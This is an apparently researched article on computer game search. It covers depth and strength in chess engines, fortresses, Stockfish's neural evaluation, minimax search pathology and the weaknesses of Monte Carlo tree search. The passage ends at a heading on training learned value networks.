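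Berliner's estimate of the computation needed to search deeper was quite good. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov in 1997, or about 23 billion in three minutes. That is more than a million times the number of leaves in the search trees of the leading programs of 1974. At Berliner's factor of 20 for every two plies, a millionfold increase adds about nine plies to the five that those programs searched, for a total of 14. Deep Blue reached 12.2 plies and used the equivalent of about two more on extensions. The close agreement is partly luck, because the programs of 1974 skipped many moves that Deep Blue searched.

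Berliner misjudged how much computing power would become available and how much a program needed to play like a master. Belle reached that level 14 years before a machine as fast as Deep Blue existed. But the winning design also used some of what Berliner had asked for, searching unevenly and following forcing lines far beyond its normal depth. After the 1996 defeat, Deep Blue's designers judged its search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Berliner himself helped develop a chess machine, Hitech, which Dr. Dobb's dates to 1985.

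### What another ply is worth

Thompson measured the value of depth by playing versions of Belle against each other. With searches of 3 to 9 plies, each extra ply raised playing strength by roughly 200 Elo points. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76% in a match. The gains were somewhat smaller at the greatest depths, but programmers disagreed for years about whether returns really diminished, because most experiments had too few games to settle the question.

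Heinz ran a much larger test with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. In seven matches at depths from 5 to 12 plies, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. The experiment, including a calibration match, took 17,150 games and showed diminishing returns from deeper search with 95% statistical confidence.

Later data from programmers' forums support the same conclusion. Curves posted in *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a thread that included Hair, put the gain from an extra ply at 551 × d^−0.724 Elo points for the engine Fruit and 681 × d^−0.903 for Houdini, where d is the depth. At 10 plies, these formulas give about 104 and 85 points, roughly half of Thompson's figure. In *Diminishing return*, Rebel reported that the engine ProDeo gained 93 points by searching 15 plies instead of 14. That match had only 101 games, so the true gain could easily be 50 points higher or lower.

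Faster hardware also adds less playing strength than it once did. *The New Chess World Champion*, written about 18 years after Kasparov's defeat, estimated that doubling the speed added about 30 Elo points, compared with about 50 a decade earlier.

Part of the explanation is that as search gets deeper, each extra ply changes the chosen move less often. Guid and Bratko (2007) studied this with three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The pattern of diminishing returns depended on the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function, so the benefit of an extra ply varies between engines.

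In all these matches the deeper version was still stronger, although theorists have constructed game trees in which searching deeper makes decisions worse. But self-play can miss evaluation errors, because two copies of the same engine share an evaluation function and so misjudge many of the same positions. If both overrate a drawn ending, neither may be able to exploit the other's mistake, and the match result will not show it.

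### Fortresses

In a fortress, the side with less material has a defence that the opponent cannot break. In a simple example, White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file, and Black has only a king, on h8. The pawn must promote on h8, a dark square that the bishop can never control, so White cannot drive the black king out of the corner and the game is a draw.

A horizon effect disappears once the search is deep enough to include the loss that the engine was delaying. In a fortress there may be no such event to find, so a deeper search often repeats the wrong score. If White is a bishop and a pawn ahead in a drawn fortress, a material count puts White four points ahead, and the score is the same after 10 plies of manoeuvring as after 40. The rules allow a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but that takes 100 plies, and White can restart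 the count by advancing the pawn.

This can cost an engine a win. Suppose it can enter this drawn ending, which it scores at +4, or keep a two-pawn lead in an ending that it would win, which it scores at +2. It chooses the drawn ending because that score is higher. A losing engine can make the opposite mistake, choosing a line that leaves it with more material over a fortress that would save it.

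Engines now look up the bishop ending in a tablebase, a database of exact results for positions with few pieces. Fortresses with more pieces need an evaluation function that recognizes them. Berliner had made a similar point in his thesis with an endgame that White wins with an extra pawn. Adding one pawn for each side makes it a draw, although White is still a pawn ahead.

Missing knowledge is not always easy to add. The evaluation hardware in Deep Thought 2, an intermediate machine in the Deep Blue project, could not detect when the two sides' bishops were on opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. Its designers corrected for this in software. The correction slowed the machine and caused numerous anomalies where the hardware and software searches met, but they kept it because the knowledge was so important. For Deep Blue, they built patterns for some common drawn endgames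 into the chips.

### Stockfish's neural evaluation

In 2020 Stockfish adopted a neural network for its evaluation function. Programmers had first used this type of network in shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the project trained it on the scores that searches of moderate depth gave to millions of positions. The network therefore learned to estimate directly the result of a search several plies deep. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of the calculation.

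In a 60,000-game test, the network version was about 93 Elo points stronger than the version with the handwritten evaluation. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network version searched only about half as many positions a second. If halving an engine's speed lowers its strength by 30 to 50 points, the better evaluation alone added roughly 120 to 140 points. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. A game pair is usually two games from the same opening, with the engines swapping colours.

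The meaning of the score has also changed. According to the notes for Stockfish 16, a score of +1 in recent versions means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, whatever the material on the board. A high score for a fortress is therefore a wrong prediction of the result.

The network can also learn the mistakes of whatever supplies its training scores. Stockfish now trains on evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network. If Leela scores a fortress as a win, Stockfish's network may learn to do the same.

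Stockfish 18 gave the network information about which pieces are under threat, which a static score needs to account for a fork. According to the release notes, changes to the search, including a method called correction history, help the engine evaluate fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but the notes include no figures for fortresses. Overall, version 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17.

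Stockfish 19 followed on 5 September 2026, the date NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) gives for the official release code. The developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, with more than three times as many game pairs won as lost. They trained the new network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. They also removed a smaller second network, in use since version 16.1, and the engine became stronger in positions where it had performed poorly.

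## Why deeper minimax search can make decisions worse, 1979–2010

Around 1980, two researchers working separately built mathematical models of how search depth affects errors, and in both models deeper search increased errors. Chess programmers, however, knew from experience that searching another ply makes a program stronger.

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) summarises a proof from Dana Nau's 1979 doctoral thesis that, in infinitely many game trees, deeper search makes the choice of move increasingly random, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. Don Beal of the University of London had hoped to calculate how much a search improves on the raw evaluation, but found that in his model search made the evaluation slightly less reliable. He published the result in 1980 and later included it in his thesis, *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999). Nau called the effect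 pathology, and cases where more search makes decisions worse are now called search pathology.

### Pearl's board-splitting game

The best-known example is a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl invented to study how efficiently search procedures work. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) describes the rules. Each square of a board gets a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins. A game on a 32×32 board always lasts ten moves.

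This game has a uniform tree, so every position offers the same number of moves and every game has the same length. The result on one final square gives no information about the result on the square next to it.

A natural evaluation function counts the 1s on the remaining board, since more 1s make a win for the last player more likely. The count becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. Nau calculated how often a minimax search using this count finds the right move when one of the two moves wins and the other loses. Choosing at random would be right half the time. With 13 moves left to play, a one-ply search chooses correctly 61.6% of the time. The figure falls to 58.9% at five plies, 57.0% at nine and 52.1% at eleven, though it rises briefly at ten. At twelve plies the search always chooses correctly, because it reaches positions where the count is perfectly accurate.

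In short games with two moves per position, deeper search does not make decisions worse. With seven moves left, the success rate rises from 76.2% at one ply of search to 81.1% at five. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, tested games of the same length in which players cut the board into five strips instead of two. The success rate then fell from 59.4% at one ply to 53.8% at five.

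### How errors grow from one ply to the next

A simplified model shows why deeper search can make decisions worse. In the model, every position has two moves and is a win for one side or the other. The side to move loses only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. If the side to move can win a share p of the positions at every level of the tree, and neighbouring positions are independent, then 1 − p = p², which gives p = 0.618. With any other share, nearly all positions far from the end of the game would be wins for the same player.

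The evaluation function makes mistakes at random. Let eL be the chance that it scores a lost position as won, and eW the chance that it scores a won position as lost. The error rates one level up follow from the two kinds of position:

- A lost position has two successors, both won for the opponent. The search scores the position correctly only if it is right about both, so the new eL is 1 − (1 − eW)².
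- A won position has at least one successor that is lost for the opponent. The search gets the position wrong only if it scores both successors as won for the opponent. If both are really lost, that takes two mistakes, with probability eL². If only one is lost, it takes a mistake about that one and a correct score for the other, with probability eL(1 − eW). Weighting the two cases by how often they occur makes the new eW equal to [(1 − p)²eL² + 2p(1 − p)eL(1 − eW)]/p.

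Starting from an evaluation that is wrong 10% of the time about both kinds of position, the formulas give these results:

| Search depth | Lost positions scored as won | Won positions scored as lost | All positions scored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 plies | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 ply | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| 2 plies | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| 3 plies | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% |
| 4 plies | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% |
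| 10 plies | 25.3% | 48.0% | 39.3% |

On the first ply, the error rate for lost positions almost doubles, because a mistake about either successor is enough to make the position look won. The error rate for won positions falls, because a mistake about the winning move is sometimes harmless. But the won positions at one level are the successors of the lost and won positions at the next, so errors pass back and forth between the two groups and become more frequent. After ten plies the search is wrong 39.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for calling every position a win for the side to move.

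Beal calculated how fast error rates close to zero grow with search depth. With two moves per position, the overall error rate rises by a factor of 1.24 per ply. The factor is 1.97 with ten moves and 2.82 with 40, which is slightly more moves than a typical chess position has. More moves give the search more chances to find one that the evaluation overrates, as in the optimizer's curse. At 2.82 per ply, if the evaluation is wrong about one position in a million, a four-ply search would be wrong about 63 times in a million.

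### Wrong values and wrong moves

Beal's calculation is about the value of a position, but a player has to choose a move. He listed this difference as one of six possible reasons why his model disagreed with practice. An engine that overrates all its moves equally gets the value wrong but still picks the best move. If instead one move wins, the other loses, and the evaluation swaps them, the engine correctly rates the position as won but plays the losing move.

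The choice of move matters only in positions with one winning and one losing move, which make up 47% of all positions in the two-move model. If the engine picks at random when the scores are equal, its chance of choosing the losing move in these positions is the average of eL and eW for a search one ply shallower. That chance is 10.0% for a one-ply search, 13.1% for two plies, 18.0% for four and 36.7% for ten. Beal's distinction is real, but in this model deeper search makes the choice of move worse as well as the values.

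Nau's theorem covers trees in which every position where the choice of move matters has m right moves and n wrong ones. For nearly all such trees and nearly all patterns of error, the chance of choosing a right move approaches m/(m + n), the same as choosing at random, as the search gets deeper. This happens because deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all the moves receive the same score, which leaves the engine no basis for choosing between them.

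Pearl suggested combining the scores by treating them as independent probabilities that each position is won. A player with two moves that each have a 60% chance of winning then has an overall chance of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Minimax returns 60% because it takes only the maximum. Nau tested Pearl's rule on the board-splitting game with 13 moves left. The success rate rose from 62.0% at one ply to 67.7% at eleven, where minimax had fallen to 52.1%. Both rules used the same leaves and scores, so depth alone did not cause the decline under minimax.

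The improvement led to few extra wins in play. Nau had the two methods play 3,200 ten-move games at each search depth, and Pearl's rule won no more than 54.9% of the games at any depth. To win many more games, a player has to choose better moves on most turns, and on most turns the two methods were about equally good.

### Related values in neighbouring positions

Chess positions are not independent of each other. A move changes only a few squares, and a player a rook ahead before a move is usually still a rook ahead after it. Nau tested whether this dependence matters by changing only how values were assigned to the final squares of the board. He assigned +1 or −1 at random to each branch of the tree and put a 1 on a final square if the sum along the path to it was positive. Two positions reached by different moves from the same position then share every branch value except the last, so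 their prospects are similar.

With the same rules and evaluation function, the pathology disappeared. With 13 moves left, the success rate rose from 91.0% at one ply to 98.6% at eleven. It also rose with depth in games with up to six moves per position. Kaindl, in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* (1988), mentions another variant without the pathology, in which neighbouring positions share many of their successors. Chess positions also share some successors, because players can often reach a position by several orders of moves.

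Beal came to the same explanation and added it to his model. In the new model, a fraction f of positions have successors that all have the same result, and the rest are random as before. Errors have less effect in the uniform positions. If every move wins, the engine has to misjudge all of them to score the position as lost. With 16 moves per position, search reduces the error rate once f is above about 0.3. At f = 0.7, his formula has the error rate falling by about a quarter per ply even with two moves per position, and by much more with 16.

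He then measured f in the ending of king and pawn against king, for which complete tables of exact results existed. With the pawn on the edge of the board, 17,773 positions had successors that all had the same result, and 2,870 had successors with mixed results. If the results had been scattered randomly, the counts would have been about 5,000 and 15,000. The measured f was 0.8 for these positions and 0.7 to 0.75 for pawns on other files, well into the range where search helps. One simple ending can't establish whether this holds for all of chess, and Beal stressed that such figures are averages over all positions, including many that no sensible game would reach.

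Pearl doubted that the results in real games were so closely related. He thought they seemed related partly because people consider only reasonable moves, whereas a stupid move can spoil almost any strong position. Kaindl replied that a program searching every move spends most of its time on stupid moves by both sides. Most of its leaves are so lopsided that one more blunder would not change who is winning. Kaindl's argument fits the chess programs of the time, but it applies less well to an engine that prunes most of the stupid moves and spends its time on close decisions.

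### Finely graded evaluations

Both original models treat an error as a complete reversal, in which a win becomes a loss. Real evaluation functions give many different scores, and small errors are more common than large ones. The model in *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) uses real numbers for the values of positions, and realistic errors in those numbers are enough to remove the pathology.

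Search can shrink graded errors. Suppose the engine has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and all four resulting positions are truly worth 0. Each evaluation has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The opponent picks the lower score in each pair, which lowers the result, and the engine picks the higher of the two remaining scores, which raises it by almost as much. The final score averages −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.66. Evaluating the starting position without search would have given a standard deviation of 1, so searching two plies reduces the typical error by about a third.

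This works because the four positions are about equally good and the errors are independent. If one position is much better than the rest, the error in its evaluation passes up the tree unchanged. If all four evaluations share an error, the search doesn't reduce it.

A fine scale also prevents ties. In a 1983 paper, Nau proved that moves almost always tie in a deep search if even bad positions have a high enough chance of getting the highest possible score and that chance depends only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions. When the scores are independent, the chance has to exceed about 38% with two moves per position, but only about 6% with 50. A function with three or four possible scores could easily give bad positions its highest score that often. A chess evaluation measured in hundredths of a pawn almost never gives a bad position its highest score.

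Search can help even when the evaluation contains no information. Beal reports a 1994 experiment with Smith in which minimax improved on completely random evaluations. The highest of 20 random scores tends to be higher than the highest of five (on average, 1.87 against 1.16 for scores from a standard normal distribution). A search over random scores therefore favours positions where the engine has many moves and the opponent has few. In chess those positions tend to be good, so the overestimate that comes from picking a maximum is useful here.

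### Early endings and sharper evaluations

Every game in Pearl's original version ends at the same depth, whereas a chess game can end in checkmate after a few moves. Pearl showed that scattering final positions at random through the tree removes the pathology, because the search scores them without error. According to *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, the pathology disappears if each position's probability of ending the game exceeds a certain threshold.

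Kaindl objected that such positions are too rare in chess to explain much. In statistics from the program Merlin at the fourth world computer championship, checkmates and stalemates usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions in a search, and the search was very useful even when it reached none. He thought the idea works better if it includes forced wins of material. A fork that wins a rook doesn't end the game, but a search that reaches the capture can show fairly reliably who is winning. The evaluation function usually doesn't account for the fork until the rook is gone.

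The remaining explanation is that evaluations become more accurate as the game goes on, so a deeper search uses better scores. Pearl calculated that, for this explanation to hold in the class of games he studied, the error rate had to fall by more than half with every extra ply. Beal's factors agree fairly well with this, since an error rate that grows 1.97 times per ply with ten moves available has to fall by 49% per ply to stay constant. Even the count of 1s in the board-splitting game, which becomes much more accurate toward the end, did not improve fast enough.

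Kaindl saw no such improvement in the evaluation functions of chess programs. Pearl's threshold assumes independent values, so a smaller improvement might be enough in a real game. Still, this is the proposed cause with the least support in chess.

### The 2010 synthesis

Most of these studies varied one property of a game at a time. In *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007), Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues varied three together and found that pathology increases with the number of moves per position and decreases as evaluations become finer-grained and neighbouring positions more alike. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) then brought the competing explanations together, using simulations of several artificial games and experiments on real ones.

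The team included Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, who had also explained the success of minimax by related values in 1982.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, who found similar behaviour in the search method of later Go engines, summarise the three factors in the 2010 explanation:

- The branching factor is the number of moves per position. A higher number makes pathology worse.
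- Local similarity is the degree to which nearby positions in the tree have related values. Low similarity makes pathology worse.
- Granularity is the number of different scores that the evaluation function can give. A function with few scores makes pathology worse.

Chess has about 35 moves per position, a branching factor that favours pathology. It mostly escapes because of the other two factors, but they can fail to protect it in particular parts of the game. Nau and colleagues tested two chess endgames, versions of kalah (a game in which players sow seeds around a ring of pits and capture them) and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one person. In all three games, looking further ahead sometimes led to worse decisions. The researchers concluded that pathology was more common than people had thought, although not widespread in real games. They had modified kalah to make the experiments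 easier, so those results don't show how often the standard game is affected.

Later measurements suggest that local similarity varies a great deal within chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions 10 and 36 plies into the game, about 20,000 for each combination of depth and sampling method, and used 20-ply Stockfish searches in place of exact results. In positions that favoured the side to move, they counted how many of the alternatives to a good move would give the opponent the advantage. In 40–50% of these positions, more than 90% of the alternatives did. At 36 plies, fewer than 10% did in most of the other positions. The method has no category for draws, so it counts a score that drops from just above zero to just below it as a win turning into a loss. The share of positions where nearly every other move really loses is therefore probably smaller.

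## Monte Carlo tree search and the cost of averaging, 2006–2024

Minimax needs a good evaluation function, and Go programmers did not have one. A chess program can stop at quiet positions and count material, but most Go positions are unsettled even when no captures are possible. In 2006, Coulom proposed an alternative in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. His program, Crazy Stone, judged a position by running many playouts, in which it finished the game with largely random moves, and averaging the final scores. It built a search tree at the same time, sending more playouts through the moves that had done well so far. Crazy Stone played on a small 9×9 board and finished ahead of eight other programs in a tournament.

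Programmers now call this method Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. Standard MCTS scores a move by averaging all the scores found after it, whereas minimax assumes the best reply. Averaging makes the search less likely to choose a move because of one lucky score, but it introduces an error that minimax doesn't have.

### One visit, step by step

MCTS grows its tree by one position at a time. Each pass, or visit, has four steps:

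1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet stored.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it scores the position with a playout, a handwritten formula or a neural network. If the game is over, it uses the exact result.
4. Backup: it includes the score in the running average of every position on the path and raises each position's visit count by one.

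When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a typical search makes 1,000 to 10,000 passes.

The selection step has to balance two aims. The program should spend most of its visits on moves that look good, but it should also retry moves that may have looked bad by chance. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, borrowed a rule called UCB1 from the study of slot machines, where a gambler has to find the best machine by playing them. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, had analysed the rule for that problem. At each position, the program picks the move with the highest value of

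Q + C × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the move's average score so far, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and C is the exploration constant. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule to scores from the opponent's side. The second term is large for moves with few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate.

*Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives √2 as the typical value of C when scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, 80 through move A with an average of 0.60 and 20 through move B with an average of 0.45. With C at √2, A gets 0.94 and B gets 1.13, so the next visit goes to B. Lowering C to 0.4 sends the next visit to A instead, because A then gets 0.70 and B gets 0.64.

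Unlike a slot machine's average payout, a move's average score drifts as the search changes which replies it tries. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, despite this drift, the chance of their method choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of visits grows. They named the method UCT (UCB applied to trees). The program keeps sending more visits to the best reply, so the average approaches the minimax value.

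### Twenty-nine harmless replies and one refutation

A small example shows how gradually this happens. The opponent has 30 replies to the engine's move. The engine wins after 29 of them and loses after the other, the refutation. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Minimax scores the move at −1, because the opponent will play the refutation. If the engine samples all the replies equally, the average is 28/30, or about +0.93.

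The Chess Programming Wiki describes UCT as a way to deal with this flaw. UCB1 also chooses the opponent's replies, so visits concentrate on the refutation. The figures below assume that every visit returns the correct result for the chosen reply and that the exploration constant C has its usual value.

| Visits to the move | Visits to the refutation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | +0.93 |
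| 100 | about 13 | +0.74 |
| 1,000 | about 680 | −0.36 |
| 10,000 | about 9,500 | −0.90 |

The average takes about 500 visits to fall to zero, although the search tried the refutation within the first 30 and scored it correctly. If the refutation works only when the opponent follows it with further precise moves, the refutation's own average is misleading at first and the correction takes longer.

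Minimax would be better than averaging here, but it is worse when the scores are noisy. Coulom compared the two methods on positions from Crazy Stone's games against itself. He measured the error in Go points, against the value his final method gave after twice as many playouts.

| Playouts | Average error, averaging | Average error, taking the maximum | Typical error, averaging | Typical error, taking the maximum |
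|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 | +37.0 | 6.4 | 41.7 |
| 1,024 | −4.9 | +7.9 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | −0.6 | +1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 65,536 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

With few playouts per move, the move with the highest score is probably the luckiest one, as in the optimizer's curse. Averaging gives too low a value because it includes visits to inferior moves, but its root-mean-square error is much smaller than that of the maximum until the search has made tens of thousands of playouts. Crazy Stone used a mixture of the two that moved from the average towards the maximum as playouts accumulated.

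The result is similar in chess when the program has no chess knowledge. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) matched UCT against minimax programs that evaluated each unfinished leaf with a single random playout. When both searched about the same number of positions, UCT scored 74% against a two-ply search, 94% against four plies and 96% against six.

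Early scores also stay in the average after the search has found something better. If n visits have averaged v and every later visit scores 1, the average reaches a target τ after n(τ − v)/(1 − τ) more visits. A winning move that averaged 0 over its first 1,000 visits needs about 2,333 more visits, all scoring 1, to reach 0.7. Ramanujan and colleagues thought another way of combining scores might work better, but they warned that simply switching to minimax tends to be very brittle.

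### Shallow traps

UCT soon did well in Go, while attempts to repeat that success in chess failed. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) traced much of the difference to positions it called search traps. A move leads into a level-k trap if the opponent can then force a win within k plies. A level-1 trap allows an immediate checkmate, and a level-3 trap allows mate in two moves. A minimax search of k + 1 plies always detects a level-k trap.

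One study looked for traps in 200 grandmaster games and in 200 games where a third of the moves were random and the rest were picked using a chess program's evaluation. After 47 plies, about 12% of the grandmaster positions had a trap of level 5 or lower, and up to 15% of the positions from the other games did. Such traps are rare in Go, where players win by controlling territory over the whole board and a game seldom ends abruptly.

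The researchers then gave UCT about as much search effort as minimax needed to find each trap. Scores ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the trap move should have scored close to −1. These are UCT's estimates for one position at each level:

| Trap level | Move UCT rated best | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
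| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move lower every time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was 0.01 or less. To check whether UCT had given the trap too few visits, the researchers started the search inside it. UCT soon found the forced loss at level 3. At levels 5 and 7 its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, even after it had searched ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It did find the level-7 loss in some runs. It spent nearly 70% of its time below the fifth ply in the level-5 trap and nearly 95% below the seventh ply in the level-7 trap, exploring positions past the point where the opponent could have won.

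Better evaluation did not solve the problem. In their other study, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the playouts with GNU Chess's evaluation function. This made UCT far stronger, but with 50,000 iterations per move it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same function. They also looked for "soft traps", where the opponent can force a large advantage rather than a win. Of 50 grandmaster games, 52% had at least one position where two-ply and eight-ply searches disagreed significantly about the value of the best move.

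If traps are the cause, adding a little minimax to MCTS should help most in games with many traps. Baier and Winands tested this in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, using four games and minimax searches of one to six plies that detected only forced wins and losses. Their baseline could already mark a move as a proven win or loss, so it was harder to improve on than plain UCT. The table lists the four games from most traps to fewest, with the best hybrid's score over 5,000 games at one second per move.

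| Game | Best hybrid's score against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Catch the Lion (a small version of shogi) | 94.8% |
| Breakthrough | 67.3% |
| Connect-4 | 72.1% |
| Othello | 50.8%, no significant difference |

The order is not perfect, partly because minimax slowed the playouts badly in Breakthrough, which has more moves per position than the other games. But the largest gain came in the game with the most traps, and Othello, where traps appear almost only at the end of the game, showed no gain.

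Averaging can also keep a search from finding a win. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) analysed a chain of choices for a single player. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of almost 1, stopping at each later step gives a little less, and only reaching the end gives exactly 1. The averages therefore keep leading the search to stop early. With 25 steps, one variant of UCT needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ visits to reach the end for the first time, while trying every sequence of choices takes about 34 million steps. The rule that AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use to select moves has the same worst case if the policy network favours neither option. The result shows how weak the long-run guarantee is rather than how MCTS usually performs, because the chain is designed to mislead the search and the proof assumes that the search keeps revisiting outcomes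 it already knows.

### When more visits make the choice worse

A search that misses traps may still improve slowly with more time. In a study presented at a planning conference in 2024, Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT could instead get worse as it searches more, as minimax does in Pearl's board-splitting game.

They designed artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, one move picked at random keeps the win, and each of the others loses with a fixed probability called the critical rate. The rate ranges from 0, where every move by a winning player keeps the win, to 1, where only one does. The program creates positions only when the search reaches them, so the games can be extremely large.

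To make the evaluation errors realistic, the researchers took two sets of about 100,000 chess positions, each set reached by a different way of choosing moves. They recorded Stockfish's score for each position without search, and used a 20-ply search to sort the positions into wins and losses. The scores of wins and losses overlapped considerably, especially in positions from strong play. The researchers then gave each position in the artificial games a score drawn at random from the wins or the losses, whichever matched its true result.

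The main experiment used games 50 plies long, with three branching factors, five exploration constants and both sets of chess scores. For each setting, UCT searched 500 games with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. The researchers compared how often UCT chose a winning first move at each iteration count with how often it did so after 10 iterations.

More search led to worse decisions in every setting at a critical rate of 1. This also happened in games of 200 and 2,000 plies, and with scores from an Othello program. The decline was clearest at a rate of 0.9 when there were many moves per position and a high exploration constant, and it almost disappeared at 0.5.

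These results don't separate the effects of averaging from those of evaluation errors, because the scores were noisy. Minimax with alpha-beta also got worse with depth in these games, mainly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. This happened even though the scores were finely graded, which should help protect against minimax pathology according to the 2010 explanation.

Nguyen and Ramanujan isolated the effect of averaging by giving UCT the true result of every position. They proved that in games with a critical rate of 1, UCT with a search of N visits gets worse with more search if the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)). With a constant that large, the exploration term outweighs any difference in scores, so UCT spreads its visits evenly and fills the tree level by level.

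The averages then lose the information that the search needs. Take a game with two moves per position, where one first move wins and the other loses. The shares of positions below each move that are won for the first player are:

| Plies below the move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
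| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

The gap halves with every ply, and most positions in a full tree are near the bottom. Eventually the two averages are so close that the choice can depend on which positions the search happens to have reached on its unfinished last level. Minimax with the same perfect scores would find the winning move after one ply.

In the study's formulas, each ply multiplies the gap by 1 − γ(1 − 1/b), where b is the number of moves per position and γ is the critical rate. The gap therefore shrinks much faster when the critical rate is high. With 30 moves per position, the factor is 0.03 at a critical rate of 1, 0.13 at 0.9 and 0.52 at 0.5. When a single mistake often reverses the result, the positions a few plies down are very weak evidence of who was winning at the start.

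The error in the theorem comes from giving weight to moves that a good player would not choose, and it shrinks if the search concentrates on the best moves. Every score in the theorem is correct, so a more accurate evaluation function can't help. This differs from the failures in which a search selects a position that the evaluation overrates. More exploration, which researchers had earlier suggested as a remedy for UCT's slow convergence, causes the error here.

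For 1,000 visits, the theorem's condition requires an exploration constant of about 8,500, roughly 6,000 times the usual value. In the experiments with perfect scores, the decline appeared at much lower constants, but still only when exploration was high. UCT also showed little or no decline in Pearl's board-splitting games, although these had to be small enough for the whole tree to fit in memory.

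It is unclear how much of this applies to chess. Many of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had critical rates above 0.9, a range where UCT often got worse with more search in the artificial games. But the rate varies between positions in a chess search, while each artificial game has a single rate throughout. The artificial scores also have independent errors, whereas an engine often misjudges neighbouring chess positions in the same way. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test whether UCT gets worse with more search in any real game. They recommended that anyone using MCTS plot the quality of its decisions against the number of visits before relying on a longer search.

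## Learned value networks under search, 2016–2026

Go programs that judged positions by random playouts never got past strong amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaGo became much stronger by adding two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search: a policy network to choose which moves to search first, and a value network to estimate who will win. AlphaGo used playouts alongside its value network. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped them, as did open-source engines that follow its design, such as KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess.

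These engines learn from games they play against themselves, so the search affects which of the value network's errors training will correct.

### How the two networks guide the search

AlphaZero selects moves in its tree with a rule called PUCT, which Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, set out. At each position, the program picks the move with the highest value of

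Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. As in UCB1, Q is the move's average score, N and n count the visits to the position and to the move, and C is the exploration constant.

In the earlier example, a position has 100 visits, 80 through move A with an average of 0.60 and 20 through move B with an average of 0.45. With C set to 1, if the policy network gives each move 50%, A gets 0.66 and B gets 0.69, so the next visit goes to B. If it gives A 90% and B 10%, A gets 0.71 and B gets 0.50, so the next visit goes to A.

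The value network scores each new position in place of a playout. After the search, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

Unlike UCB1, PUCT doesn't have to try every move at least once. This saves many visits in Go, where most legal moves are bad, but it can also make the search miss a refutation. With the exploration constant C at 2, a reply that the policy network rates at 1 in 10,000 has an exploration bonus of only 0.02 after 10,000 visits to the position. If that reply refutes the engine's move, the search may not try it before the engine has to play.

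The exploration bonus for a move shrinks as the move collects visits, so a long search chooses moves mainly by their average evaluations. Haque (2021) points out in *On the Road to Perfection?* that a long search therefore follows the value network more than the policy network. If the value network misjudges a whole group of positions, searching longer can replace a good first suggestion from the policy network with a bad move.

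### Training on the results of games

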